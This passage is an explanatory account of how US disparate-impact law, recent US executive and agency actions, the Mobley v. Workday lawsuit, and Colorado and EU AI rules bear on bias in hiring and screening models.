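An audit of finished models covers only the column for ordinary text. If the gap there is zero, post-training may have removed the bias or added an opposite bias of the same size. Testing the models trained on text with exchanged names would show which happened. OLMo 3 would be a good starting point, because its developers publish its training data and the versions saved after each stage.

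## Whether unequal results count as discrimination in law

In the United States, whether an employer can legally use a screening model that favours one group depends largely on how the difference in results arose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification.

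The program at St George's is a clear example of disparate treatment, because Franglen added points for being a woman or having a non-European name. Someone harmed by a neutral procedure that uses biased data will usually have to argue disparate impact instead. The company with the prejudiced managers, for example, could delete group membership from its files, promote everyone above 70 percent and have no wish to hold anybody back. The managers may have discriminated when they wrote their ratings, but the people running the model did not. Choosing a neutral formula in order to discriminate is still disparate treatment, so the bank that scored applicants by postcode to avoid lending to Black people would be guilty of it.

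Disparate impact has never applied to every kind of decision. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims in housing and employment, including claims of age discrimination at work, but it ruled in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination. A defendant who challenges a risk score under the Constitution therefore cannot win just by showing that its false positive rates differ by race.

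### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and a passing score on general tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

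Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less impact.

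For the first step, many employers use the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. When the company used postcodes, it promoted 450 of the first group's 1,000 employees and 50 of the second group's 1,000. The ratio is

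5% ÷ 45% = 0.11.

To reach 0.8, the company would have to promote 360 people from the second group.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and a loose form of demographic parity. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people. In the audit that swapped names on applications, GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 90 percent of candidates with Black-coded names and 92 percent of those with white-coded names, a ratio of 0.98, which easily passes the rule. But passing would give an employer little protection, because the candidates in each pair differed only in their names, and that looks more like disparate treatment.

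### How biased labels affect a claim

At the second step, the company would point out that its model predicts good ratings accurately. The Guidelines accept a significant correlation with important parts of the job as evidence that a test is valid. But they also tell employers to check the measure of performance for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores, and warn that supervisors' ratings may be biased. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's validation study partly because supervisors had ranked employees by a vague standard. American employment law therefore recognised the problem of label bias long before hiring models existed, but someone still has to show that the ratings are wrong.

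The same problem arises at the third step. Suppose the company has 500 posts to fill, and an employee proposes drawing lots among the 1,000 people who pass the skills test. About 250 winners would come from each group. According to the files, only 75 percent of the winners would have good ratings, compared with 87 percent of the people promoted by the model with postcodes. A court that trusted the files would conclude that the employee's alternative selects less competent people. In fact everyone promoted under either method is competent, but the employee would need independent evidence to prove it.

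### What liability for results prevents and what it encourages

The best argument for disparate-impact liability is that it covers barriers nobody intended, as it did at Duke Power. This matters more when software makes the decisions. A worker whose manager marks her down because of her race can sue over that decision. But if a model learns from a thousand such decisions and then rejects her, there may be no prejudiced person left to sue, although the harm is the same. The employer also holds the data needed to find the problem, and the risk of losing a case gives it a reason to look.

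The argument against such liability is that it can push employers to decide by race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer could face a claim based on a statistical comparison. Proving that a requirement is job related can be expensive, and the cheapest defence may be to equalize the groups' promotion rates. The company could bring its ratio up to 0.8 by promoting 310 more people from the second group without checking whether they could do the job. In Coate and Loury's model, a rule of that kind can give workers less reason to train. Title VII also forbids denying anyone a promotion because of race.

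How much pressure employers feel to balance their results by race depends on the second and third steps. An employer has little reason to do so if it can easily defend a good test in court, so the objection is much stronger if even a good test is hard to defend.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The pass rates were:

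| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant exam | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Ratio to white pass rate | | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Captain exam | 64% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Ratio to white pass rate | | 0.59 | 0.59 |

All ten candidates eligible for the vacant lieutenant posts were white. Of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

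They won by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was lawful only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Besides showing that the results failed the four-fifths rule, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

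An employer that corrects its software by group could face the same kind of suit. Group-specific thresholds on job tests are plainly unlawful, because Title VII has expressly banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. The law is less clear on reweighting the training data by group, and *Ricci* does not settle the question. The Court said in that case that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A company that reweights its data before it scores any applicants can argue that it is doing just that. An opponent can answer that the weights depend on people's race and are meant to change how many of each race succeed.

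Replacing a bad measure for everyone is safer. If an independent check showed that the managers' ratings were wrong, the company could stop using them for a reason that did not depend on the racial balance of the results. It should collect that evidence before it sees who would gain from the change.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 opinion

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). EEOC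 chair Andrea Lucas then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's existing reading of the law was constitutional.

The answer came on 9 June 2026 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). This office advises the executive branch on the law. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to decide by race. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to detect practices that are probably cases of intentional discrimination. It proposed three changes:

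- Courts should presume that requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job related. An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose.
- The person suing must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the particular practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The person suing must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account.

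These changes would make label bias very hard to challenge. The company with the prejudiced managers could defend its model as a reasonable way to find well-rated staff, and nobody would have to check the ratings. The employee who proposed the skills test would then have to prove that it works equally well, when the only records are those same ratings, which show it working less well.

The Office's strongest support comes from recent Supreme Court decisions. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate limits could lead to quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office would read Title VII the same way.

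*Griggs* is harder to fit into this reading, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office may be right about Duke Power, but the Supreme Court said in *Griggs* that good intentions do not excuse a practice with unjustified effects.

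The third change also has a weakness. The words "equally effective" are not in the statute, and the Office adds them in square brackets when it quotes the third step. The Office takes the requirement partly from *Wards Cove*, a Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989, but under the 1991 Act the meaning of an alternative practice should follow the law as it stood the day before, on 4 June. The Office also relies on a 1988 opinion that four justices joined, so its reading is defensible, though less secure than the Office suggests.

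Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC officials published on 1 July. The officials argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They say the Office gives no evidence that the established rules make employers decide by race, and that it relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems for unjustified barriers.

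The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts. As Husch Blackwell notes, workers can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. In practice, the opinion affects the government's own work. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*, employees who take discrimination complaints to the EEOC will probably find it harder to succeed.

The EEOC has also been withdrawing its older advice. On 30 June it rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance mattered for biased data because arrest records are an uneven proxy for crime. According to the National Law Review, the agency's published agenda also included rescinding its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines,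 with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC would then no longer tell employers to check their performance ratings for bias, though other agencies could keep their own interpretations.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit to test these rules on AI is about Workday's software, which employers use to collect and sort job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down.

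The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records his claim that Workday's tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data. He alleges that one tool is trained only on a company's current employees, and that it can detect when an employer disfavours applicants from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If true, this would be both label bias and under-representation in a single product, but no court has found that any of it happened.

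So far the court has ruled on which claims may continue. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. If that theory holds, a software company can be liable for screening applicants even though it doesn't hire them.

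On 16 May 2025 she allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. At that stage the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations that Workday had subjected them all to the same practice. In 2026 she held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, and on 6 July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that question, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

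In June 2026 Lin let the claims under California law go ahead, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave gaps in a work history and screen people out because of it. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

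Evidence about the software itself has been hard to get. Law360 reports that a judge ruled in June that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. An employer or vendor can therefore test for bias through its lawyers and withhold the results from the people suing it. Workday did have to hand over some demographic reports it files with the government, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

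The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

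If rejection rates were the same with and without the features, the plaintiffs would struggle to prove causation. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection are not a representative sample of applicants, so their reports cannot show that the rates were the same. A better test would compare rejection rates for all applicants, by age and qualifications, at employers that used the features and employers that did not. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data do not include it. Leaving a protected characteristic out of the records can make discrimination harder to prove.

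The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not cover age-discrimination law, so Workday can use the opinion's reasoning more directly against the race and sex claims than against the age claim.

### Colorado and the European Union

A disparate-impact case begins after someone has been harmed. Colorado and the European Union have passed laws meant to make companies look for potential harm earlier.

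Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The definition covered unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. It exempted testing a system for bias and widening an applicant pool to increase diversity.

The law never took effect, because legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law relies mainly on telling people when a system is involved, explaining unfavourable decisions and offering human review. The state's attorney general has proposed detailed rules. Business groups have asked him to reconsider them, partly because the time to comply is short and the rules may conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

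The federal government has opposed laws of this kind. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump objected that Colorado's 2024 law might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal impact, and a federal proposal of July 2026 also targeted such state laws. The objection holds when the records are accurate and a company changes its predictions only to make the groups match, but not when the records are wrong, as they were at the company with the prejudiced managers.

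Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data directly. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the policing feedback loop. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must also state what they assume the data measure. The maker of a health program that used cost to stand for illness would have to write that assumption down, where an auditor could question it.

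These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 10 does not choose between calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity, or set a ratio like four-fifths. European equality law still determines whether an unequal result is illegal. Like American law, it lets an employer justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group. The employer must show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary, which is a stricter test than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. The AI Act does let providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it.
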